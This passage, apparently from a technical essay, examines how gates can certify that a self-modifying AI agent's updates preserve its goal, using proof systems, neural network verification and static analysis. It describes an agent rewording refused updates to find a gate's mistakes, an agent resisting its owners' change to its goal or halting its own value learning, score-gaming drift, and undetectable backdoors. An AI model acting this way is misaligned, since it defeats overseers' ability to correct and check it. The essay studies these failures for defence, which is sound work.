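One solution is to give each new gate a weaker theory. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 with an extra axiom that whatever T0 proves about updates is true, let T2 add the same axiom about T1, and so on. A gate that uses T2 can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes the drawback that each agent in such a series can prove less than the one before. The number of replacements is also fixed at the start. These drawbacks seem minor for the delivery agent. Its owners could begin with T1000 and allow a thousand new gates, and even T0 can prove that update A is harmless.

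Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a machine-checked version of this kind of step in 2015, using the theorem prover HOL4. They added an axiom that a very large infinite set exists, which let them construct a model of HOL4's logic inside the logic itself. They could then prove statements of the form "if S is provable without the extra axiom, then S". Relying on these proofs requires trusting the axiom, which is a strong assumption about infinity. To support systems that replace themselves repeatedly, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

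Another approach avoids any claim that T's theorems are true. Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, starts with a small proof checker and can install a faster one after proving that any statement the new one accepts has a proof the original would accept. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the claim is only about which proofs exist.

A gate could follow the same rule and approve a new gate if the new gate accepts only updates that have a proof in T. By induction, every later gate also accepts only such updates. People who trust T can conclude that all the updates keep the goal, even though the agent can't prove this itself. Later gates can be faster, but they can never accept an update that has no proof in T. This is probably the most useful of the solutions for certification, because the owners are the ones who need the guarantee.

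Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests using the successor only as an assistant that looks for proofs, while the original agent decides what to do with them. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The delivery agent could replace its proof searcher any number of times, since the original gate would still check every proof, but it could never improve the gate.

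An agent that considers only proofs up to some length limit can still run into the same obstacle. For a single limit, such as a million symbols, T can in principle prove that every statement with a proof that short is true. It can do this by listing all the texts of up to a million symbols and checking which are proofs, but the resulting proof would be far too long to write down. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that there is no general shortcut, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs when the limit on their length grows with a parameter.

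*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and presents two that avoid this. Any such logic has to restrict self-reference or at least one of the three Löb conditions, which rules out some ordinary steps of reasoning.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that a self-improving system mainly lacks an accurate model of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to changes in itself. Such a model might well help an agent choose better updates, but approximate trust doesn't provide the soundness the induction requires.

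*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that having another AI system judge the new gate leads to an endless regress. If the supervisor can also modify itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether its verdicts will stay correct after its next change, so it needs a supervisor of its own, and so on. The argument assumes that every supervisor is as general and changeable as the system below it. A fixed proof checker is neither general nor changeable, so the regress can end there, but the checker has to refuse updates that come without a proof.

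### When the gate measures a stand-in for the goal

Now suppose the gate never changes but checks something slightly different from what the owners want. As described earlier, a time limit on evaluation allows a gate to be both sound and complete for a bounded score. But Moser and colleagues show that a series of updates can raise that score at every step while making the agent worse.

Suppose the delivery agent has four routes to plan and the gate allows one second for each. A "fast" planner finds the best plan within the second, and a "slow" one finds it a little later. The measured score counts only the best plans found in time, while the true score also counts the late ones.

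| Version | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| Second | fast | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 3 |
| Third | fast | fast | fails | fails | 2 | 2 |

Each update makes the planner faster on one route and makes it fail on another. The gate doesn't detect the loss, because a planner that needs more than a second scores the same as one that fails. With 2k routes, the measured score can rise from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

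No update in this series is designed to deceive the gate or refers to the gate's code. The induction still works, but it only shows that the measured score never falls. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, so that the slow successes are counted again and the loss becomes visible. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted its updates to the schedule of these checks.

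The drift may be harder to notice if the agent can also revise the evaluation. Pu and colleagues point out that a higher score may then reflect a change in what the evaluation measures.

### When the gate sometimes makes mistakes

Many practical gates are only usually right. Suppose that each accepted update has a chance of one in a thousand of breaking the goal, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such update among n is

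```
1 - 0.999^n
```

If the gate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each update, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% after 100 updates, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. To keep the total risk over 1,000 updates below 1%, the gate could make a mistake only about once in 100,000 updates. Testing alone would require about 300,000 independent trials without a mistake to show this reliability with 95% confidence.

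In practice, a gate's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the gate fails only on one unusual kind of update, the agent may never propose that kind, and the risk is lower than the formula gives. But if the agent keeps rewording refused updates until one passes, it is effectively searching for the gate's mistakes, and the risk is higher.

The damage from a mistake also depends on what the gate checks at later updates. The policy for proof-carrying updates had `w = 10` as its precondition, so each proof shows only that if `w` is 10 before the update, it is 10 afterwards. If a faulty update has already set `w` to 3, later updates can pass the gate and leave it at 3. The gate could catch this by reading `w` before each update. There may be no such quick test for behaviour, and the owners might have to verify the whole planner again.

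### When an agent would choose to keep its goal

The guarantees discussed so far come from outside the agent. Omohundro argued that a self-improving agent would also protect its goal on its own. Everitt and colleagues analyzed this claim mathematically for agents that can replace their policy or utility function at every step. They found that whether such an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates its future.

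| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects from itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Its present policy or its future one | Adopting a goal that any outcome satisfies is optimal |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | It is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so harmfully |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future policy | Its later versions choose as well as the first by the original goal |

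A hedonistic delivery agent would install a scoring function that rates every plan as perfect. An ignorant one might install update C because it would expect to keep choosing plans as before.

A realistic agent would refuse both. Suppose a new planner would choose worse plans after some message the agent might receive. The agent foresees those choices and judges them by its present goal, so it expects the new planner to do worse than the old one. Since it always takes the best option, it keeps the old planner. The same reasoning applies at the next step, so this is again an induction over versions, with the agent's own judgment in place of the gate.

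The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification will do and never makes a suboptimal choice. A real agent can't always meet the first condition. To foresee the effect of update H, for example, it would have to know whether the program M halts. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, so a later version may behave badly in others.

A realistic agent can also be too protective of its current goal. If the owners decided that punctuality deserved a weight of 12, the agent would resist the change, because plans chosen with the new weight would score worse under the old one. Everitt and colleagues add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will want to stop the learning.

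In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for similar results about agents that reason with probabilities, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to doing before it knew its situation.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent makes all its decisions in a single computation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

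A more realistic theorem covers an agent that decides one case at a time without knowing what it will choose in the others, but it requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choices accurately, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present the results as mathematical sketches. Even an agent with no preference for changing its goal could change it by mistake or out of indifference.

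### How a small imperfection can grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens when its choices are only nearly perfect.

In the model, an agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit at step t is worth γ^(t−1) at the start. Its expected total is at most 1/(1−γ). The agent loses at most ε of this total through its initial choices, including any modifications it plans.

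A loss of δ from step t onwards looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1)δ at the start. The agent may accept it if this is no more than ε, so the loss can be as large as

```
ε / γ^(t-1),    up to the maximum of 1 / (1 - γ)
```

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.03 by step 101 and 1.5 by step 501. The bound reaches its maximum of 100 after roughly 920 steps, when the agent may be achieving nothing. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to this bound.

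This failure comes from discounting as well as error. Early on, the actions of distant successors barely affect the agent's discounted value, so a small tolerance for mistakes lets it install a planner that will fail later. The bound is also only an average over possible outcomes, so the agent may install a planner that fails completely if a sufficiently unlikely message arrives.

Other imperfections don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues considered agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for the near future. Self-modification does not lower these agents' worst-case performance. For instance, if the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss at any time is at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 2 with the numbers above. The agent keeps pursuing its almost correct goal because it would judge any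 further change to be worse.

These are worst cases, which assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. A fixed gate can prevent this kind of decline by applying the same standard to every version, without discounting. But the gate would have to check the planner's behaviour, because an agent can decline in this way even if its utility function stays intact.

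### Measuring drift in a language model

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to detect drift by measurement. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, improve its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering over up to 20 cycles. Feedback on each answer went into the prompt for the next attempt, so the experiment tested repeated revision through prompts, not changes to an agent's code.

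The Goal Drift Index combines four differences between the current answer and the first one: meaning (weighted 0.38), the statistical distribution of answers (0.29), structure (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The procedure stops when the index passes 0.44, a threshold set after a trial on 18 tasks. Comparing each answer with the first one, rather than the previous one, prevents many small changes from adding up unnoticed.

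| Tasks | Change in quality | Mean drift index | Violations of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | +16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | +3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications. The index tended to rise over the cycles in 68 of the 189 tasks. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards preserve alignment during self-improvement, but they didn't run the same tasks without them, so the results don't show how much difference the safeguards made. Their figures also conflict in places. They report in one passage that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

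The index is not guaranteed to be sound, and the paper describes the framework as necessary but insufficient. The index measures how much an answer has changed, which is a poor guide to whether the goal has changed. A thorough rewrite of the delivery agent's planner could score high on drift and still choose the same plans, while an edit that changed `w = 10` to `w = 3` would barely change the index.

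## When the goal is stored in neural network weights

The delivery agent keeps its goal in one number and one short function, so it is clear what a gate must protect. Suppose its owners replace `score` and `choose` with a neural network, trained on past deliveries, that reads the list of plans and picks one. The network may still trade fuel against punctuality at about 10 to 1, but the number 10 no longer appears anywhere. The trade-off comes from the combined effect of thousands or billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

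A gate can certify that the weights are unchanged by comparing hashes. But a single training step normally changes nearly all of them, so this gate would reject all further learning. The crude gate could accept any planner that left `w` alone because the goal and the planner were separate pieces of code. Doing the same for a network would require specifying which weights encode the goal, and researchers have no accepted formal definition of what it means for weights to encode a goal.

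Behaviour is easier to specify if someone can write the goal as a formula. For a network that chooses between two plans with fuel costs f1 and f2 and delays m1 and m2, the owners could require:

```
for all f1, f2 from 0 to 100 and all m1, m2 from 0 to 60:
    if f1 + 10*m1 < f2 + 10*m2 - 1, the network chooses plan 1
    if f2 + 10*m2 < f1 + 10*m1 - 1, the network chooses plan 2
```

A trained network will almost certainly make mistakes when the plans are nearly tied, and the margin of 1 allows for them. The requirement concerns only inputs and outputs, so the trade-off can lie anywhere in the weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model that is supposed to act in its users' interests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that human intentions can't provide a single fixed target, because they differ between people and change over time.

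### Bounding a network's outputs

Neural network verification applies abstract interpretation to networks. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them and an input x between −1 and 1:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The output y is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the owners need a proof that it never exceeds 1.5. Interval analysis gives h1 and h2 each the range [0, 1], so it gives y the range [0, 2] and the proof fails. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. The analysis made the same kind of mistake with update A, when it lost the connection between `w` and `d`.

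Linear bounds keep the connection by limiting each neuron with a straight line in x. The line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1 is never below h1, and its mirror image is never below h2:

```
h1       <=  (1 + x) / 2
h2       <=  (1 - x) / 2
h1 + h2  <=  1
```

The analysis adds the two bounds, which cancels x and proves that y is at most 1. Verification tools pass such bounds through a network layer by layer, a method called bound propagation.

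If the bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the problem into cases. For x between 0 and 1, h2 is always 0 and h1 equals x, so interval bounds are enough to show that y is at most 1. The other half works the same way. This method, called branch and bound, eventually gives an exact answer for ReLU networks, but each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases.

Interval bounds also get looser with depth. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of those two outputs. If a and b start between −1 and 1, interval analysis gives both outputs of the first layer the range [−2, 2], and then gives the recovered a and b that same range, which is twice as wide as it should be. After ten such pairs of layers, the ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

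Transformers, the networks behind language models, add another difficulty because their attention heads give the words of a text attention weights that must sum to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which an analysis finds the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4] for three words. The lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An analysis that leaves out the sum can't prove that the first word gets the most attention, because the ranges alone allow the first two words to tie at 0.5.

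### What current tools can verify

The tools compete each year in VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

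| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice meets a requirement across a range of flight situations | 100% of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state | 100% of 12 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image don't alter its label | 80% of 200 |
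| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels of one image don't alter its label | 100% of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel don't alter the label | 61.5% of 200 |

The overall rate is weak evidence about large networks, because almost a third of the problems concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. But the vision transformers were much harder to verify than VGGNet-16, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, so size isn't the only factor. The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude problems that a basic method could already prove, so their solved rates would be higher on an ordinary sample.

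Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer benchmark. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems with easily found counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose a false proof. ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

Most of the image properties cover only images close to one given image. A certificate for an agent's goal would have to cover every situation the agent might meet. The properties of the control systems are that broad, but the networks in those systems have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs.

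The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks at once, so a gate could check whether a retrained network's outputs always stay within 0.1 of the original's. The owners wouldn't need a formula for the goal, but they would need to trust the original network and decide how much change to tolerate.

Training can also make networks easier to verify, but less accurate. One competition network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

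### How hard exact verification can be

Agarwal's impossibility argument relies on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues for feedforward networks, which pass data through their layers in one direction. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given linear property. One way to see why is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses true, such as "a or not b or c". Represent true as 1 and false as 0, and let each input range from 0 to 1:

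```
for the clause "a or not b or c":   v = max(0, 1 - a - (1 - b) - c)
for each variable a:                r = a - max(0, 2*a - 1)
output:                             the sum of every v and every r
```

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, v is 1 for a false clause and 0 for a true one. The term r is 0 only when its variable is exactly 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach 0 only if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A tool that could always quickly determine whether the output stays above 0 could also solve 3-SAT quickly. VNN-COMP included 100 networks built this way, with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN solved them all.

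Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether any verification method can do much better than brute force. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. With d inputs, L layers and up to n neurons in each hidden layer, it has at most on the order of n^((L−1)d) regions, and brute force checks them all. They concluded that brute force is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in the blog post *Podcast about the Topic*, so their argument no longer establishes this lower bound.

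The NP-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. Froese and colleagues also show, under a separate assumption from parameterised complexity, that the problem isn't easy in general even with few inputs. The hypothesis was one reason to believe that assumption, but refuting the hypothesis doesn't disprove the assumption.

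*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a stronger result for simplified transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, and this is the problem a gate would face when checking an update that should leave behaviour unchanged.

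The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles must match. The input text lists the tiles row by row and gives each one's column number in binary. The transformer checks matches within a row by attending to the previous tile, and matches between rows by attending to the last tile with the same column number. With N-bit column numbers, a transformer of modest size can check rows of 2^N tiles. Rows this long can encode a counter so large that the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in n. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols. This hardness result holds without assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or even that P differs from NP.

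A text that long doesn't fit into any real model's context window. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that the search for an accepted text becomes decidable once the text's length is limited. If the limit counts towards the size of the problem, the search is NP-complete, much as it is for feedforward networks.

Großmann points out that all these results concern the worst case. An ACAS Xu network could have about 10^51 regions by the formula above, yet three tools answered every ACAS Xu question within two minutes each. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification stays hard even with a little random noise in the weights, which would mean that the hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights.

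### Whether interpretability could supply the specification

Interpretability research, which studies how networks arrive at their outputs, might provide the missing definition of the goal, though faster verification wouldn't. If researchers could identify the part of a network that represents its goal, a gate could protect that part and let training change the rest.

Gross and colleagues showed how an explanation of how a model works can support a proof about its performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained one-layer transformers to report the largest of K numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof requires running the model on every input. Its bound is exact, but with 64 possible values for each number and K = 4, it takes about 16.8 million runs, and each number added to the list multiplies the runs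 by 64.

A shorter proof uses the explanation that the model attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies the one it attends to. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A poor explanation weakens the bound but does not make it false, just as a wrong loop invariant leads only to a refusal.

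The bounds were tighter when the explanation matched the model more closely. But no explanation fits the weights exactly, and the remainder has no structure that a proof can use, so the proof has to assume the worst case for it in each component, and these worst-case errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues consider this the key obstacle. They suggest that estimating typical errors might help, but a gate that used such estimates would no longer be sound. An accuracy bound is also only an average, so a model proven to be 99% accurate could still do anything on the remaining 1% of inputs.

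Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued this work. Zhang and colleagues applied a related idea to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in the model's first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tested whether each head's main target stayed the same when every number in the model's representation of the sentence could shift by up to 0.0005. They certified this on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one for the other.

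This is evidence for the optimistic view, since a proof has confirmed a claim about a mechanism inside a pretrained language model. But the certificates cover very little. The researchers estimate that even shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word or word fragment, so the certified region around each input contains no other actual sentence. For deeper layers, the method normally estimates its error by sampling and adds a safety factor, which doesn't guarantee soundness. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, it certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

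A head that tracks repeated names also does something much simpler than representing a goal. To protect a goal, researchers would have to show both that a specific part of the network represents it and that no other part can override it.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

That second requirement may be impossible to meet by inspection if someone has hidden a behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can build a classifier that works normally but gives whatever answer the trainer wants when an input contains a secret signal.

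One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. If signatures are impossible to forge in practice, no efficient tester can find such an input by testing the classifier on inputs. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

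The other construction withstands even a full reading of the weights and training data. It applies to learning methods that draw random features and then learn how to combine them. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the features from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To distinguish this distribution from the honest one, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, such as detecting a faint periodic pattern in noisy data (continuous learning with errors). These assumptions rule out only polynomial-time attacks, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict them.

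An efficient gate must therefore accept honest and backdoored networks of this kind at about the same rate, since otherwise its verdicts would help to tell them apart. If it accepts 30% of the honest ones, it must also accept about 30% of the backdoored ones. A sound gate can't accept any network whose backdoor breaks the property, so a gate that is both efficient and sound must refuse practically all the honest ones too.

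The theorem covers particular learning methods and a deliberate attacker, so it doesn't show that ordinary training hides anything in this way. The attacker also has to control the random choices, so the owners could defend against the attack by supplying the random numbers themselves and repeating the training to check the result. An agent that wanted to retrain its planner would then submit the data and the training program instead of finished weights. This would rule out a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, but not a bad goal that the network learned from the data.

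### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary outputs

When a sound analysis knows nothing about a network's behaviour, it has to assume that the network can return anything. It can still prove a good deal about the program around the network. Suppose the delivery agent uses its model like this:

```
i = model(messages, plans)
if i is not a whole number from 1 to the number of plans:
    i = 1
chosen = plan number i
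```

`i` could be anything after the first line, but after the test it is certain to be the number of a plan on the list. If the model can affect the program only through the value it returns, the analysis can also prove that `w` stays at 10. L3M and the information-flow designs for language-model agents get their guarantees in a similar way.

Like the certificate for the fixed output filter, this one remains valid after any amount of retraining, but it provides no evidence about the model's goal. For example, if retraining makes the model always return 1, the agent behaves as it does after update C, and the certificate still holds.

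The owners can get a stronger guarantee by keeping the goal in ordinary code and using the network only for predictions. Suppose a small network estimates how late each plan will be, and the original `score` and `choose` use those estimates to score the plans and pick one. If a verification tool proves that the estimate is always within 5 minutes of a fixed formula based on distance, each score is within 10 × 5 = 50 of the score the formula would give. The chosen plan's score under the formula is then at most 100 above the best available. The gate would have to verify the network again after each retraining, but the goal's exact location would be known.

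## How many good updates are refused, and what that costs

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 updates and 10 of them would break its goal. A sound gate refuses those 10. If it accepts 70% of the 990 harmless updates, it also refuses the other 297. About 97% of its 307 refusals are false alarms.

More generally, let h be the share of updates that are harmful and a the share of harmless updates that the gate accepts. False alarms then make up this share of all refusals:

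```
(1 - h)(1 - a) / (h + (1 - h)(1 - a))
```

The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Harmful updates per 1,000 | Harmless updates accepted | False alarms | All refusals | Share of refusals that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 297 | 307 | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 99 | 109 | 91% |
| 10 | 99% | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 300 | 301 | 99.7% |
| 100 | 70% | 270 | 370 | 73% |

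The share of refusals that are false alarms rises as harmful updates become rarer, even if the gate works as before. A high share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the gate is bad. The acceptance rate for harmless updates is a better measure of how much the gate hinders the agent.

The 70% is only an illustration, and updates A and L can't be used to estimate the real figure because they were chosen to be awkward. The nearest measurements come from tools that check ordinary software, but these usually count alarms per operation, whereas a gate has to refuse an update if even one alarm remains. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Suppose a much better analyser raises false alarms on only 1% of operations, and that these alarms are independent. A harmless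 update with n operations then passes with probability 0.99^n, which is 70% for 36 operations, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster around common causes, so more updates would pass than this formula predicts. Even so, a gate for updates of realistic size needs an analysis with almost no false alarms.

### How Astrée got to zero

Astrée, the analyser for flight-control software, is the best evidence that a sound analysis can be this precise. It checks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% false alarm rate would mean several person-years of manual proof for a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

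Astrée's developers refined the analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that any alarm it raised was false. They took a sample alarm, worked backwards through the code to find where the analysis had lost precision, improved the analyser and ran it again. Each improvement typically removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds. On a program of 132,000 lines, the number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 for some versions. École Normale Supérieure reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes and raised no false alarms.

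Two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe the same process from the user's side. Their program had about 200,000 lines, and the first analysis raised 467 alarms. Adjusting the settings for loops and widening left 327. Many of these came from a function that looks up values in a table `C` and ends with a division of this form:

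```
result = x / (C[r+1] - C[r])
```

In the table they examined, each entry exceeds the one before it by more than 1, so the divisor can't be 0. But Astrée described `r` by a range, which lost the connection between `C[r+1]` and `C[r]`, much as an interval analysis loses the connection between `w` and `d` in update A. The engineers added an instruction to analyse the code separately for each value of `r`. This also removed alarms further on in the program and left only 11. At least one of those was real, because a sum was too large for the variable that stored it. The engineers eventually eliminated all the false alarms.

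Astrée checks hints of this kind, so a wrong hint can't hide an error. An agent could therefore attach hints to an update the same way it would attach loop invariants.

The code also made this success possible. A tool had generated most of it from diagrams, so the same patterns occurred throughout. It used no recursion, never requested new memory while running, and used pointers only to pass variables to functions. Its tasks ran in a fixed order, and it could run no longer than the maximum length of a flight. Ordinary Python code, such as that of the hyperagents, instead creates new objects in memory constantly.

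Miné's *AstréeA* describes an attempt to repeat this success on less orderly software. The programs have over 1.5 million lines and about a dozen threads, which are tasks that run concurrently and share memory. One thread can interrupt another at almost any point, so a sound analysis must cover a vast number of orderings. AstréeA analyses each thread separately, using an over-approximation of what the others might write to memory. The first version raised tens of thousands of alarms. Specialising it for these programs reduced the number to about a thousand, or one for every 1,500 lines. Astrée had one for every 12,000 lines when it was down to 11 alarms. An agent that handles messages while its tools are running is more like these programs than the A340's software.

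### Using a language model to clear false alarms

Specialists spent years refining Astrée. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave part of this work to a language model. They collected 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. In their system, Evident, the model writes a harness for each warning, which is a small program that sets up the data the suspicious code needs and then calls that code. A sound analyser called Eva examines the harness, and Evident dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the error.

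The harness may leave out the inputs that cause the error. In one driver, the code rejects a count above 16 and then uses the count to limit a loop that fills an array of 16 entries. The count is a 64-bit number, but the code copies it into a 32-bit variable. The number −(2^32 − 17) is below 16, so it passes the test, but it becomes 17 when copied, and the loop writes past the end of the array. If a model wrote a harness that allowed only counts from 0 to 16, the harness would miss the bug. Evident therefore lets each relevant numerical input take every value its type allows. It also checks that the harness keeps this full range and reaches the suspicious code.

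Li and colleagues compared Evident with looser arrangements, all using GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | False alarms cleared, of 160 | Real bugs missed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Evident | 102 | 0 |
| The model chooses the input values, with no checks on the harness | 116 | 9 |
| The model sees Eva's results and makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| BugLens, an earlier system in which the model decides | 127 | 14 |
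| Codex, a general coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |

BugLens was right about 76.5% of the warnings and Evident was right about 71%, so accuracy alone would favour BugLens, even though it missed 14 bugs. If the same rates applied to the 307 refusals in the opening example, Evident would allow 189 of the 297 harmless updates. The version in which the model chooses the input values would allow 215, but it would also allow about two of the 10 harmful ones.

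Evident isn't sound, because its checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that the harness covers everything the driver can do. It missed none of 40 bugs, but that result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. Imprecision in Eva contributed to 22 of the 58 false alarms that Evident didn't clear. Incomplete information about the surrounding code contributed to many of the others, for instance when the analysis used simplified stand-ins for functions the driver calls.

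### What a "soundy" tool gives up

Many practical tools give up some soundness to reduce false alarms. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "soundy" for an analysis that over-approximates most of a programming language but deliberately ignores some of the behaviour of certain difficult features. The paper describes unsoundness as ubiquitous among practical whole-program analysis tools that are reasonably fast and precise.

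One such feature is running code that the program has assembled as text. In Python, an update could contain this line:

```
exec("w" + " = 3")
```

A soundy gate that ignores `exec` would find no assignment to `w` and would issue a false certificate. Ignoring `exec` may be acceptable when looking for bugs in ordinary software, but a self-modifying agent has good reason to generate and run code. Aviation rules are stricter. Under the standard DO-333, which Chapman quotes in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, an analysis counts as formal only if it never asserts a property that doesn't hold.

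Smaragdakis (2016) points out that an analysis that is sound for a restricted version of a language is typically unsound for the full language. A gate can be sound for all updates if it refuses any update that uses a feature outside the restricted version, but it then also refuses every harmless update that uses those features.

### Counting what a restriction excludes

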